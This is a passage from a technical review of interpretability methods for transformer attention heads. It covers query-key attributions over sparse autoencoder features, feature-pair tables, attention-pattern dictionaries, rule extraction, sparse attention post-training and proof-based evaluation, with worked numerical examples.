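One head is still not precise enough, because the first head's output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Other heads in the same layer have different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter. The objection about M would apply to the cosines alone, but Gurnee and colleagues also measured attention on text. Each head's attention peaked at a different distance from the end of the line, as predicted from the weights.

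No single direction in this subspace represents "45 characters" or "nearly full", so an analyst who read these heads' singular pairs one at a time could describe every pair correctly and still miss the comparison. Gurnee and colleagues found it because they knew which two quantities to plot, and they note that this is much harder for concepts without an obvious scale.

### Simplified heads on unfamiliar text

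If a few dimensions explain a head's attention, deleting the others should change little. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using text unlike the text they had used to choose the dimensions. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the second-layer head attends to the most recent unclosed bracket.

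The simplified model kept only the strongest directions from an SVD of this head's combined queries and keys, collected on 1,000 training sequences. With four dimensions, it made nearly the same predictions as the original model on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, it often disagreed with the original, which remained almost perfect. With eight dimensions, it still failed on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly.

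The strongest directions seem to have captured coarse properties, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. These were enough for familiar sequences, but the model needed finer distinctions for new ones, and the simplification had removed the directions that contained them.

The same thing happened in four-layer models trained on Java code. Reducing heads to 16 of their 64 dimensions did more damage on other programming languages than on Java, but no more on deeply nested Java than on ordinary Java. The largest gap came from one head that appeared to be an induction head. When the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code, simplifying this head left 75% of the original model's correct predictions unchanged in Java, and as few as 61% in the other languages.

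Heads that match exact tokens may need many dimensions, whereas matching a category took one dimension in Llama. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), which replaces attention layers with many simpler heads, reports that performance suffered when the query-key spaces were too small. It suggests that an induction head may have to match "the previous token is X" for many different X.

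Friedman and colleagues chose directions by how much queries and keys vary along them, but a direction's effect on the score also depends on M. Contrastive covariance is better targeted, and its subspaces have been tested by intervention. However, apart from the new objects, the test prompts followed the same templates as the prompts that produced the subspaces, so success on them does not rule out the kind of failure that appeared with new bracket structures.

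A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues made the bracket head put all its attention on the highest-scoring token, the model did slightly better than the original on very deep nesting. The original had often ranked the right bracket first but spread too much attention over the others. Anyone who had studied only the simplified head would have expected the original model to get those cases right.

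## Writing an attention score as a sum of feature pairs

Contrastive covariance requires an analyst to name a feature before looking for it, whereas training an SAE produces thousands of candidate features without this step. If we write the residual stream at two positions as sums of these features, the attention score between those positions splits into one term for each pair of features. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions.

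### Multiplying out the score

An SAE gives each feature i a fixed vector f_i. At each position the feature also has an activation, which measures how strongly it is present and is zero for most features. With activations a_i at the query position and c_j at the key position, the two residual stream vectors are

x_q = Σ_i a_i f_i + b + ε_q

x_k = Σ_j c_j f_j + b + ε_k

Here b is the SAE's bias, which is the same at every position, and ε is the error, meaning whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Features, bias and error on the query side each meet features, bias and error on the key side, so multiplying out x_q^T W_QK x_k gives nine groups of terms. The term for features i and j, once divided by √d, is

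QK attribution(i, j) = a_i c_j × (f_i^T W_QK f_j / √d)

The activations depend on the text. The expression in brackets, the pair weight, depends only on the weights of the model and the SAE.

Suppose the head dimension is two. After division by √d, the query is the sum of (2, 0) from feature A, (0, 1) from feature B and (0.5, 0.5) from the bias. The key is the sum of (2, −1) from feature C, (0, 3) from feature D and (−1, 0) from the bias. Neither sum has an error term. Each entry below is the dot product of one query part with one key part.

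| | Feature C | Feature D | Key-side bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Feature B | −1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Query-side bias | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 4.5 | −2.5 | 5.5 |

Adding the parts first gives the query (2.5, 1.5) and the key (1, 2). Their dot product is 2.5 + 3 = 5.5, which matches the sum of the nine terms. An analyst would usually sort the terms by size and start with A–C at 4 and B–D at 3.

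The key-side bias changes the score at every key position by the same amount (apart from differences in normalisation), so, like GPT-2's key bias, it has no effect on the attention pattern. The query-side bias does affect the pattern, because its term with feature D raises the score of any token that has D, whatever the query token is.

Layer normalisation fits into the sum if one takes its divisor from the forward pass and treats it as a constant. With rotary encodings, each feature pair's weight depends on the distance between the two tokens. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* proposes a way to keep one fixed matrix at the core of the formula even in models with rotary encodings and query and key biases.

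### An earlier version in GPT-2

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same double sum over features to GPT-2 small. Ge and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for the embeddings, the attention layers and the MLPs, so each term also shows which earlier parts of the model produced its two features.

One of their texts reads "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." An induction head in the sixth layer attends from the second "Web" to the first "M", which helps the model predict another "M". In this score, the largest terms pair "Web" features at the query with features at the key that mean "the previous token was Web". Researchers had long supposed that induction heads make this match, and here it appears in the terms of a single score.

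A head in the second layer attends to square brackets whatever the current token is. Ge and colleagues traced this mainly to the interaction between a bias term and bracket features, so a list of feature pairs alone would have left out the main cause. They caution that their findings concern particular inputs and might not hold for others.

### Tables of pair weights

A pair weight doesn't depend on the text, so one can compute it for every pair of features in the dictionary. The result resembles a table of token preferences, but it also works in later layers, where features describe the residual stream better than embeddings do.

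*Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams*, a post about a 2-billion-parameter Google model, does this for the heads of one middle layer. It uses about 16,000 features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, so each head's table of feature pairs has roughly 270 million entries. The post lists the largest entries for two heads, with labels that GPT-4o had written for the features.

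In one of these heads, many of the largest entries come in fours:

| Query feature | Key feature: legal terms | Key feature: structured data in code |
|---|---|---|
| Legal terms | 0.3235 | −0.3160 |
| Structured data in code | −0.3337 | 0.3228 |

The post calls such groups "mutual-exclusion tetrads". Each group probably reflects one fact about the head rather than four. A head that compared tokens along a single direction, with legal text at one end and code at the other, would produce this pattern of signs. The products of the two diagonals would also be equal, and here they are 0.104 and 0.105.

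Other entries are harder to understand. In the other head, the largest weight is −0.10, between a query feature for numbered lists and a key feature for the Hall of Fame. The list feature appears repeatedly near the top of that head's table, perhaps because the normalisation coefficients amplify it. The post found QK tables harder to interpret than OV tables and attributes this partly to poor labels. It also left out rotary encodings and did not test the entries on text, so some of the largest may belong to features that never occur together.

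Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, ran such a test on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They computed pair weights between all the features of one layer's SAE for every head in the next layer. They then applied the softmax to each row, treating every feature in the dictionary as a separate token in one text. They called a feature a query specialist if it gave more than 95% of its attention to ten others in at least one head, and a key hub if the ten features that attended most to it gave it more than 25% of their attention on average.

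To test whether query specialists and key hubs matter in real text, they took the text that activates each feature most, removed the feature from the residual stream and measured the change in the head's attention. For comparison, they removed a feature of similar size that was active at the same token but was neither a specialist nor a hub. Removing a query specialist changed the attention pattern more than removing the comparison feature in 93–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, and the change was typically about a hundred times as large. For key hubs, the figure was 88–98% of pairs.

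This is good evidence that the tables can identify which features influence a head, but weaker evidence for individual entries. For query specialists, Liu and Deng measured how much the whole pattern changed, not whether the ten features picked out by the table lost attention. The effects of the key hubs were also small in absolute terms, at around 0.001 of each later token's attention.

The simulated attention also differs from attention in real text. It leaves out position, and it makes each feature compete with the whole dictionary, although only a small fraction of features are active in any one text. It also normalises each feature separately, as if that feature made up the entire residual stream. Liu and Deng found that this barely changes the ranking of features compared with no normalisation, but they did not compare it with the normalisation used on real text. The share of query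 specialists was 54% in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama. They attribute this gap partly to Llama's larger dictionary.

Computing these tables requires no forward pass, but learning the features does. Ge and colleagues trained each of their GPT-2 dictionaries on activations from a billion tokens of text. Labeling the features usually requires forward passes too, because researchers look at the texts that activate each one.

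### Attributions on a prompt

Attributions for a particular score also require the activations a_i and c_j from a forward pass. Kamath and colleagues computed these attributions for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an SAE for the residual stream at every layer. In each example, they identified the heads that carried the relevant information from one token to another, then ranked the terms in those heads' scores. They tested explanations by steering features, which means making them stronger or weaker than they were on the original text.

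In the "Aunt Sally" text, the heads that copy "Sally" to the second "Aunt" seem to combine terms that raise the attention score for any name with terms that raise it specifically for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues intervened on the "name of aunt or uncle" features, they changed only these heads' keys, not the values the heads copy. The model's switch to generic aunt names must therefore have come from a change in where the heads attended, not from a loss of the name itself.

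This explanation depends on an earlier step, in which other heads mark "Sally" as an aunt's name. In those heads, the largest terms pair a "first name" feature at "Sally" with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the token before. Kamath and colleagues left out position, so if a text contained several titles, these terms would not explain why "Sally" attends to the nearest one.

A variant of the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and breaks off after a second "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". Two matches contribute separately to the attention score. A "Mary" feature at the query pairs with a "token after Mary" feature at the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" features on the two sides pair with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak. If the head used only one direction on each side, the product of the two matching terms would have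 to equal the product of the two cross terms, as it nearly does in the Gemma table. Matching terms of 4 and 3, for example, would need cross terms with a product of 12. The head therefore uses at least two directions on each side. This account leaves out the query-side bias, which also raises the scores of names in general.

### Antonyms and multiple choice

Given a French sentence that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand" (large). The group's earlier method had shown features for "small" leading to features for "large", but not why the model gave the antonym instead of repeating the word. The terms that Kamath and colleagues highlight include features for "opposite" on the query side and for adjectives on the key side. When they suppressed the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to suggest "petit" or near-synonyms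 such as "faible" (weak). It still found the right concept but no longer reversed it. Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect. The heads therefore use the "opposite" features to select the antonym.

The multiple-choice example asks what year the Second World War ended, with 1776 as A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C, and the model answers "B". The heads that carry this answer attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Part of the attention score comes from the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Query features that indicate a multiple-choice question add to the score and strengthen this tendency.

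Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B, and in some runs also added it to the tokens of A or C. The model's answer changed with the feature, which they took as confirmation of the mechanism. The experiment shows that the heads rely on a label the model has already computed, but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The label seems to come from features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but the SAE's errors hid the inputs from other tokens, and Kamath and colleagues could not trace it further.

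### Heads that check whether two things fit

The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Two sets of heads compare the stated colour with "banana" directly. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall that bananas are yellow and then compare that colour with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

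| Heads | Yellow meets banana | Red meets banana | Written to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | Raises the score | Lowers the score | Plausible property |
| Discordance heads | Lowers the score | Raises the score | Discordant statement |

In the "yellow" version, the concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" and write features that lead to "Yes". The discordance heads do the same in the "red" version, except that their features lead to "No". The information at "banana" is much the same in both versions, so the answer depends on which heads attend to it. A method that treats attention patterns as fixed can't explain this.

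In the main test, Kamath and colleagues kept the "yellow" question but strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". This is their most complete experiment because it traces the effect from the features to the attention to the answer. In another experiment, scaling up the output of just one of these heads reversed the answer.

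Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. This may be because several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement. A "Yes" would then require a match on every aspect, so one clear mismatch would be enough for a "No".

The same heads seem to check arithmetic. When the question is whether 18 + 5 = 23, the concordance heads attend from "23" to "5", mainly because "5" matches a query feature for numbers that go up in steps of five. If 6 replaces 5, the signs reverse and the discordance heads attend instead. Again, there was no clear evidence that the model computed the sum first.

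The weights support this account even without SAE features. In the concordance heads, the QK matrix tends to have positive eigenvalues, which tends to give pairs of similar vectors high scores. In the discordance heads, the eigenvalues tend to be negative, which favours mismatched pairs. But eigenvalues don't show which properties a head compares, and Kamath and colleagues say they don't yet know how general these checks are.

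### Whether the features are the model's own units

The terms add up to the score however the two vectors are split, so an exact sum is not evidence that the model uses those particular parts. Changing only the size of the dictionary can change which feature pairs rank highest. Suppose one pair contributes 10 to a score, and a larger dictionary splits each of its two features into one with 60% of the vector and another with 40%. The single term becomes four terms of 3.6, 2.4, 2.4 and 1.6. The total is the same, but another pair that contributes 4 would now rank first. Liu and Deng give a similar argument for why larger dictionaries yield fewer specialists.

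Another approach splits the weights instead of the activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) wrote each weight matrix of a small four-layer language model as a sum of rank-one pieces. They trained the pieces with the goal that any one input needs only a few of them, and that removing any combination of the rest hardly changes the output. An attention score is then a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query piece and a key piece.

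The resulting list is quite different from one based on SAE features. In the second layer, one query piece was needed on 96.7% of tokens and one key piece on 99.8%, and most attention scores involved at least one of them. Together they produce attention to recent tokens, and removing the query piece greatly reduced that attention. The two pieces seem to represent a default behavior of the layer rather than a property of the text.

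Other pieces are more selective. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and matches key pieces for "it" and "there". It responds to most forms of "to be", but usually affects the model's output only after "it", "there" or a related word, because a term needs both a query piece and a key piece. The match is crude, so a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

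The two approaches also differ in how much the weights alone can show. In most SAEs, activations are never negative, so the sign of a pair weight shows whether the pair raises or lowers the score. The input to a weight piece can have either sign, so Bushnaq and colleagues had to take each piece's typical sign from data for their static tables.

Steering gives some reason to trust the SAE features, because changing them changed Haiku's attention and answers in sensible ways. But steering a feature also moves the residual stream along any overlapping direction, so these results can't show that the feature is the exact unit the head uses. The labels are another source of error. When Luger and colleagues tested their year head on every year, its range was narrower than the feature attributions had suggested.

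### Errors, biases and the other keys

The SAE's error affects a score more than it affects a single vector, because both the query and the key contain error. As a rough guide, if features account for 80% of what a head uses in the query and 80% of what it uses in the key, feature pairs account for 64% of the score. Kamath and colleagues chose SAEs on the residual stream partly because, with the alternatives they tried, errors built up from layer to layer until the errors dominated the attributions.

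Bias terms are often large too, as in GPT-2's bracket head and in Haiku's preference for names and correct answers. They are less of a problem, because a query-side bias term can be interpreted as a preference the head has regardless of the query token. The list is misleading only if the analyst leaves these terms out.

Even a complete and accurate list of terms explains only one score. In the worked example, suppose another token has feature C but not D. Its key is (1, −1) and its score is 1, so the first token scores 4.5 points higher and gets about 90 times as much attention. The largest term in the first token's score, A–C at 4, is the same for both tokens. The difference comes entirely from D's terms with feature B and with the query-side bias. Someone who looked only at the top of the first token's list would wrongly conclude that the head attends more to the first token because of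 A–C.

The number of terms that are irrelevant in this way probably varies from head to head, but there are signs that it is often large. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* also tests ordinary SAEs trained to reconstruct a head's queries and keys. These SAEs needed about 16,000 features, as many as for the much wider residual stream, to reproduce the attention patterns about as well as the paper's own method. The paper concludes that much of the variation in queries and keys does not affect attention.

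Comparing the lists for two tokens solves the problem when the analyst knows which two to compare. In a long text, the important fact may be that some feature lowered the score of a token the head would otherwise have attended to, and the negative term appears only in that token's list. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms at every position, including the negative ones, but acknowledge that they have no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory effects, so for now someone has to look for them by hand.

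## Reducing the feature pairs to a short table or a set of rules

A dictionary of n features gives n² pairs of a query feature and a key feature. One public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features per layer, which makes about 604 million pairs for each head and 87 billion for all 144 heads. Most of these pairs probably never affect attention on real text, and there are too many for anyone to read. Some researchers have tried to delete the pairs that make no difference, others to turn the strongest pairs into rules about words, and others to retrain the model so that there is less attention to explain.

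### Dictionaries trained on the pattern

In 2024, Sharkey's group trained two dictionaries, one for queries and one for keys, on one layer of GPT-2 small at a time. Each represents the normalised residual stream with a few active features and uses them to output the queries or keys for all 12 heads in the layer. The dictionaries are trained to reproduce the model's attention pattern rather than its query and key vectors, so the main loss is the KL divergence between the pattern they produce and the model's own. A penalty keeps most features at zero.

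One further loss combines reconstructed keys with the model's real queries, and another combines reconstructed queries with its real keys. Without these losses, the dictionaries could learn queries and keys that had both been rotated in the same way, which would give the correct attention pattern even though the vectors were wrong.

The group did this for layers 2, 6 and 10 (counting from zero), with 2,400 features in each dictionary. On average only 14 to 20 features per dictionary were active at once, and the reconstructed patterns looked very close to the real ones. But between 80% and 95% of the features died in training, meaning they stopped activating on any text:

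| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Pairs of live features, over 12 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 0.9 million |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 0.5 million |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1.5 million |

### Masking the pairs

The full table of pair weights for a layer has 2,400 × 2,400 × 12 entries, or about 69 million. The largest entries may belong to features that never occur together, so the group trained a mask instead of selecting entries by size. The mask gives every entry a multiplier that starts at 1. The loss again compares the resulting attention pattern with the real one, and a penalty pushes the multipliers towards zero. An entry tends to survive only if removing it would change attention on the training texts.

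The mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 entries, less than 0.1% of the table. This figure overstates the mask's effectiveness, because removing entries for dead features has no effect. The group estimates that the mask removed 80–90% of the entries among live features.

Some of the surviving pairs make sense. In layer 10, the same pair was the most active for attention to names in both L10H0, which copies names, and L10H7, the copy-suppression head. The key feature responds to names. The query feature responds to places where a name would be a natural next word, which fits McDougall and colleagues' view that the query of L10H7 contains a prediction. A second query feature, for titles that usually come before a name, also matched the name feature, but more strongly in some heads than in others. The group suggests that this may be why GPT-2 has several heads that seem to do the same job, since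 each may specialise in some of the contexts that call for a name. Another pair links months to earlier numbers, perhaps to guess the date. Many other features and pairs were hard to interpret.

The query and key features were also active on far more tokens than SAE features usually are. The texts that most activated one of these dense query features had no visible theme, and the group labelled it with three question marks. But the masked table showed that one of its strongest partners, in several heads, was a key feature active only on the start-of-text marker. The query feature therefore seems to send attention to the first token, which is a way of switching a head off. Such a feature would need to be active often. It might also account for some of the attention sink that remained when Ran-Milo and colleagues removed GPT-2's query biases.

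This was early work on three layers of one small model. The group thought it had probably trained the dictionaries poorly, and it had not tried restarting dead features during training, which is the standard remedy. The method also has to build the full table before shrinking it, so the quadratic growth remains a problem for larger dictionaries.

### Pairing features one to one

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried to avoid the quadratic growth in the number of feature pairs in *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic. In their method, QK diagonalization, each query feature interacts only with the key feature that has the same index, so a dictionary of 10,000 features has 10,000 pairs instead of 100 million. The pairs' contributions add up to an attention score, the softmax turns the scores into a pattern, and training reduces the squared error between this pattern and the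 real one.

With one direction on each side of a pair, the method failed to both match the real patterns well and use far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. In almost every version, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the match to the real patterns, however many features the dictionary had. The remaining features were mostly dead when Jermyn and colleagues trained on one head at a time, and tended to cancel out when they trained on all the heads in a layer, half raising the scores and half lowering them.

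The induction features were often interpretable and more specific than "repeat what came next last time". Some handled only surnames, and others only syllables in words starting with C or K. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that no reasonable number of one-dimensional pairs may be enough to reproduce the patterns, so they turned to pairs with several dimensions on each side. Lee and colleagues' later results make this plausible, since matching an object's identity took nine or ten dimensions in Llama. When Jermyn's team published QK attributions later in 2025 (Kamath and colleagues), they went back to scoring every pair of active features and sorting the list.

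*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* also reports unused parts, since most of the simpler heads that replace an attention layer are inactive. Attention may depend on fewer distinct matches than researchers had allowed for, or all these training methods may have the same weakness. None of the experiments rules out the second explanation.

### Smaller tables from the weights

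The method Bushnaq and colleagues used to split weight matrices into pieces gives a much smaller table. In the second layer of their four-layer model, only 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces were live, which makes 720 pairs for the whole layer. Each pair still has a different strength in each head and, because the model uses rotary encodings, at each distance. One pair, for example, combines the query piece that is almost always needed with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and some common words. This pair draws attention to the last boundary between phrases or sentences, and is strongest at some distance from the query.

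A short table is useful only if it leaves out nothing important. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the pieces that their method rated as needed for each token, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. This test covered all the weight matrices they decomposed, including those of the MLPs, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from attention. They also had an optimiser search for the most harmful way to remove pieces rated as unneeded. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160, so some of the discarded pieces evidently matter in combination.

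*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) shortens the list more bluntly. For each head in GPT-2 small, it keeps the 16 query units and 16 key units with the largest weights, computes all 256 pairs, and tests only the five strongest on prompts. This takes little compute, but it would miss a pair with a modest weight and very active features. The approach would be safe if a single pair usually dominated a score. In one example in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which uses a variant of the SAE, one pair was much stronger than all the others. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" text, however, Kamath and colleagues found that many pairs contributed independently.

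### From pairs to rules

Even a short table explains only where a head attends. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to describe what the head then outputs, using rules a person can read. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the output of each head in GPT-2 small, and looked for rules that predict when one of these output features is active. For the head's input, they used the public SAEs with 24,576 features.

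Each rule depends on two numbers. The attention score of a query feature and a key feature is their pair weight, as before. The value score of a key feature measures how much it raises or lowers the output feature once the head attends to it. Friedman and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule has a positive attention score and a positive value score. Their illustration is "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", where a city earlier in the text and the current word "speaks" together promote "English". It works like a skip-trigram, except that features take the place of single tokens.
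- An absence rule has a key feature that attracts attention but has a low or negative value score, such as "Montreal" in the same sentence, since people there mostly speak French. They call this key feature a distractor.
- A counting rule arises when several matches compete, so that the result depends on how often each one occurs.

To see how an absence rule works, suppose the current word is "speaks" and ten other tokens in the text score 0 and have no effect on the output. The "Canadian city" feature adds 2 to a token's score and 1 to its value. The "Montreal" feature adds another 2 to the score but subtracts 1.5 from the value. "Toronto" has only the first feature, so its score is 2 and its value is 1. "Montreal" has both, so its score is 4 and its value is −0.5.

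| Cities in the text | Weight on "Toronto" | Weight on "Montreal" | Push towards "English" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 0.42 | – | 0.42 |
| Montreal | – | 0.85 | −0.42 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.76 | −0.28 |

"Montreal" pushes against "English" and also takes attention away from "Toronto". The second effect alone would weaken the prediction. If the value of "Montreal" were zero, the push in the last row would still fall from 0.42 to 0.10.

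In GPT-2, for example, one first-layer output feature is active at the end of web addresses, following the rule "[://] … [com]", but is inactive if the address contains "twitter". The value score of "twitter" is −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so it hardly reduces the feature's activation directly. But its attention score with "com" is higher, at 0.097 compared with 0.079 for "://", so it draws attention away from "://".

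Counting can work in a similar way, with a repeated token competing with an attention sink for attention. Suppose the exponentiated score is 10 for the sink, 2 for each occurrence of "games", and negligible for everything else. One occurrence gets 17% of the attention, two get 29% in total, and three get 38%. An output feature with a threshold at 30% would switch on at the third occurrence. Friedman and colleagues found a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times, though they report only a few examples of counting.

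### Choosing and testing the rules

For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues cut the 604 million possible pairs to 10,000 candidates. They took the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each one, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They then ranked the candidates in two ways. The weight-based ranking multiplies the two scores and requires no text. The gradient-based ranking gives every pair a multiplier of 1, as in the mask above, and measures on a set of training examples how strongly the output feature responds to a small change in that multiplier.

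They tested the skip-gram rules on 100 randomly chosen output features from each head. For each feature, they collected the texts that activated it most and an equal number of random texts in which it was inactive. A set of rules predicts that the feature is active if any of its pairs is present, with the query feature at the current token and the key feature at the same token or an earlier one. Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall is the share of real activations that the rules predict.

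Most features could be described well with around 100 skip-gram rules, and some needed far fewer. One first-layer feature responds to "then" after an earlier "If", and a single pair explains most of its behaviour. Another is active in texts about cars and needs a longer list, with keys such as "vehicle" and "truck" and queries such as "cruise" and "sober". The gradient-based ranking reached higher recall with fewer rules but had lower precision. Features in later layers generally needed more rules, and the rules predicted them less well. A rule about features is also a rule about words in the first layer, where an input feature corresponds to particular tokens, but in later layers each input feature needs its own description.

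The test was lenient because the active examples were the strongest available and the inactive ones were random, so near misses were rare. For example, a rule that predicts "English" after any Canadian city would be wrong for Montreal, but the random examples would seldom include such a case. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours recall over precision. They also counted precision as perfect whenever a set of rules predicted no activations.

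### Why lists of top examples hide absence rules

A distractor keeps a text off the list of top examples that researchers use to label a feature. Someone labelling the web-address feature would see a page of addresses and write "end of a URL", with no reason to notice that none of them was from Twitter. Adding random inactive texts would rarely help, because few of them contain a web address. To find the exception, researchers have to search for key features that draw attention away from the expected match. Kamath and colleagues could so far find this kind of inhibitory effect only by hand.

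Friedman and colleagues automated the search for each output feature's top pair and checked whether any other key feature had both a higher attention score with the same query feature and a negative value score. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had such a distractor (over a third, according to their introduction). The share grew in later layers, and a majority of features overall had one.

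These shares probably overstate how often absence rules matter. With 24,576 features, some key feature may well meet both conditions by chance, and the search doesn't consider whether it ever occurs alongside the other two features. In real text, only 5–25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor. Those examples had lower activations on average, and an experiment suggests that the distractor was responsible. Friedman and colleagues put one to four copies of the distractor's most typical word in front of texts that matched a first-layer rule, and the output feature became weaker with each copy.

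The rules also leave out some of what determines attention, because each uses one feature per token, while a score is the sum of many pairs. For example, "if" and "then" may match in meaning while features for their positions lower the score because the words are far apart. Starting from key features with high value scores could also miss the features that determine where the head attends. For an output feature that means "the previous token was an adjective", position determines where the head attends and meaning determines what it copies, so the search would start from the adjective features. Jermyn and colleagues found some evidence that models jointly learn where to attend and what to copy, which would make such cases less common but not rule them out.

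### Retraining the model to attend less

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) change the model, rather than its description, to reduce the number of attention edges. An edge is one query position attending to one key position in one head. Each remaining edge still has a score made up of many feature pairs, but there are far fewer scores to explain.

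A softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, so the method adds a gate to every attention weight. The probability that a gate opens depends on the query-key product, and is 99.97% for a product of 8, 50% for 0 and 0.03% for −8. If the gate stays closed, the model multiplies that attention weight by zero. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a target. It automatically increases the pressure to close gates when the loss is under the target and reduces it when the loss is over. An additional term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

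Loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Perplexity therefore rose by roughly 2% and 4%. OLMo also kept most of its performance on a set of standard benchmarks. GPT-2 now used only 0.22% of its edges, and OLMo 0.44%. On a text of 64 tokens, the length used for GPT-2, an average head has fewer than ten edges, so at most positions it attends to nothing. The extra training took one week for GPT-2 and two for OLMo on a single high-end GPU.

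A score must also be high enough to open its gate, regardless of the other tokens' scores. A list of the terms in one score therefore explains more than it usually would. A head can also close all of its gates, so it no longer needs a sink. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token dropped sharply after the third layer and was close to zero from the sixth layer on, while in the original GPT-2 it stayed high.

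### How much simpler the circuits become

To measure the gain, Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. They ranked components by replacing each one's activation with its activation on an altered prompt, then kept only the highest-ranked ones and froze the rest.

| Comparison | Original model | Sparse model |
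|---|---|---|
| Heads needed by GPT-2 to copy a string of letters | 61 | 9 |
| Heads needed, across tasks and both models | – | 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer |
| Edges needed, across tasks and both models | – | 5.4 to 97 times fewer |

The gain in edges partly follows from the training, which had already removed more than 99% of them. Comparing the number of heads is fairer, and by that measure the gain is useful but much smaller.

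Draye and colleagues also traced how features at one position influence features at another. In the sparse GPT-2, they needed 16 times fewer edges and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original GPT-2 to account for 90% of these effects, and the computation for a prompt took minutes instead of hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which the model completes with "small", five heads carried 80% of the effect from the features for "large" to the answer, compared with more than forty in the original. With only five heads to examine, they could study why each one attended to "large". The keys depended mainly on features for "opposite" and "large", and the queries on features for text in brackets or quotation marks.

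They describe this as agreeing with Kamath and colleagues' analysis of antonyms, but the "opposite" features that mattered in Claude 3.5 Haiku were in the query, and here they are in the key. Both results could be right, since the models and prompts are different. Two models can evidently use similar features for the same task and still match them differently.

### Which model the explanation is about

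The same doubt applies to the sparse model and its original. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 on two tasks and found that 40–50% were the same. When they compared each sparse head's edges with the strongest edges of the corresponding original head, only 5–10% coincided, against 2–5% for heads paired at random. They conclude that the extra training reorganised the computation rather than simply pruning it. They don't consider this a failure, because their aim was to make the model easier to understand, not to preserve the old circuits.

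If a company deployed the sparse version of GPT-2, an explanation of its attention would describe the model in use, and 2–4% worse perplexity might be acceptable. For the original GPT-2, the sparse circuits are only hypotheses, because the additional training term constrains only the predictions, and similar predictions are weak evidence of a similar mechanism. One could test a hypothesis by checking whether the nine copying heads also copy in the original model, but the two models share so few edges that an account of which token attends to which will often not hold for the original.

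## Proving what a head does from its weights

Most of the tests so far involved running the model on a sample of texts and trusting that other texts would give similar results. Gross and colleagues set a stricter test, turning the explanation into a proof of a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all possible inputs. A correct explanation shows which inputs can be treated alike, which makes the proof short. If the explanation also leaves little out, the bound will be close to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for grading explanations however researchers found them.

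Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation, applied to the weights of any model of this design, never returns more than the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one model. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Without any calculation, one can prove only that accuracy is at least zero. The longest proof runs the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model.

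### A model small enough to check completely

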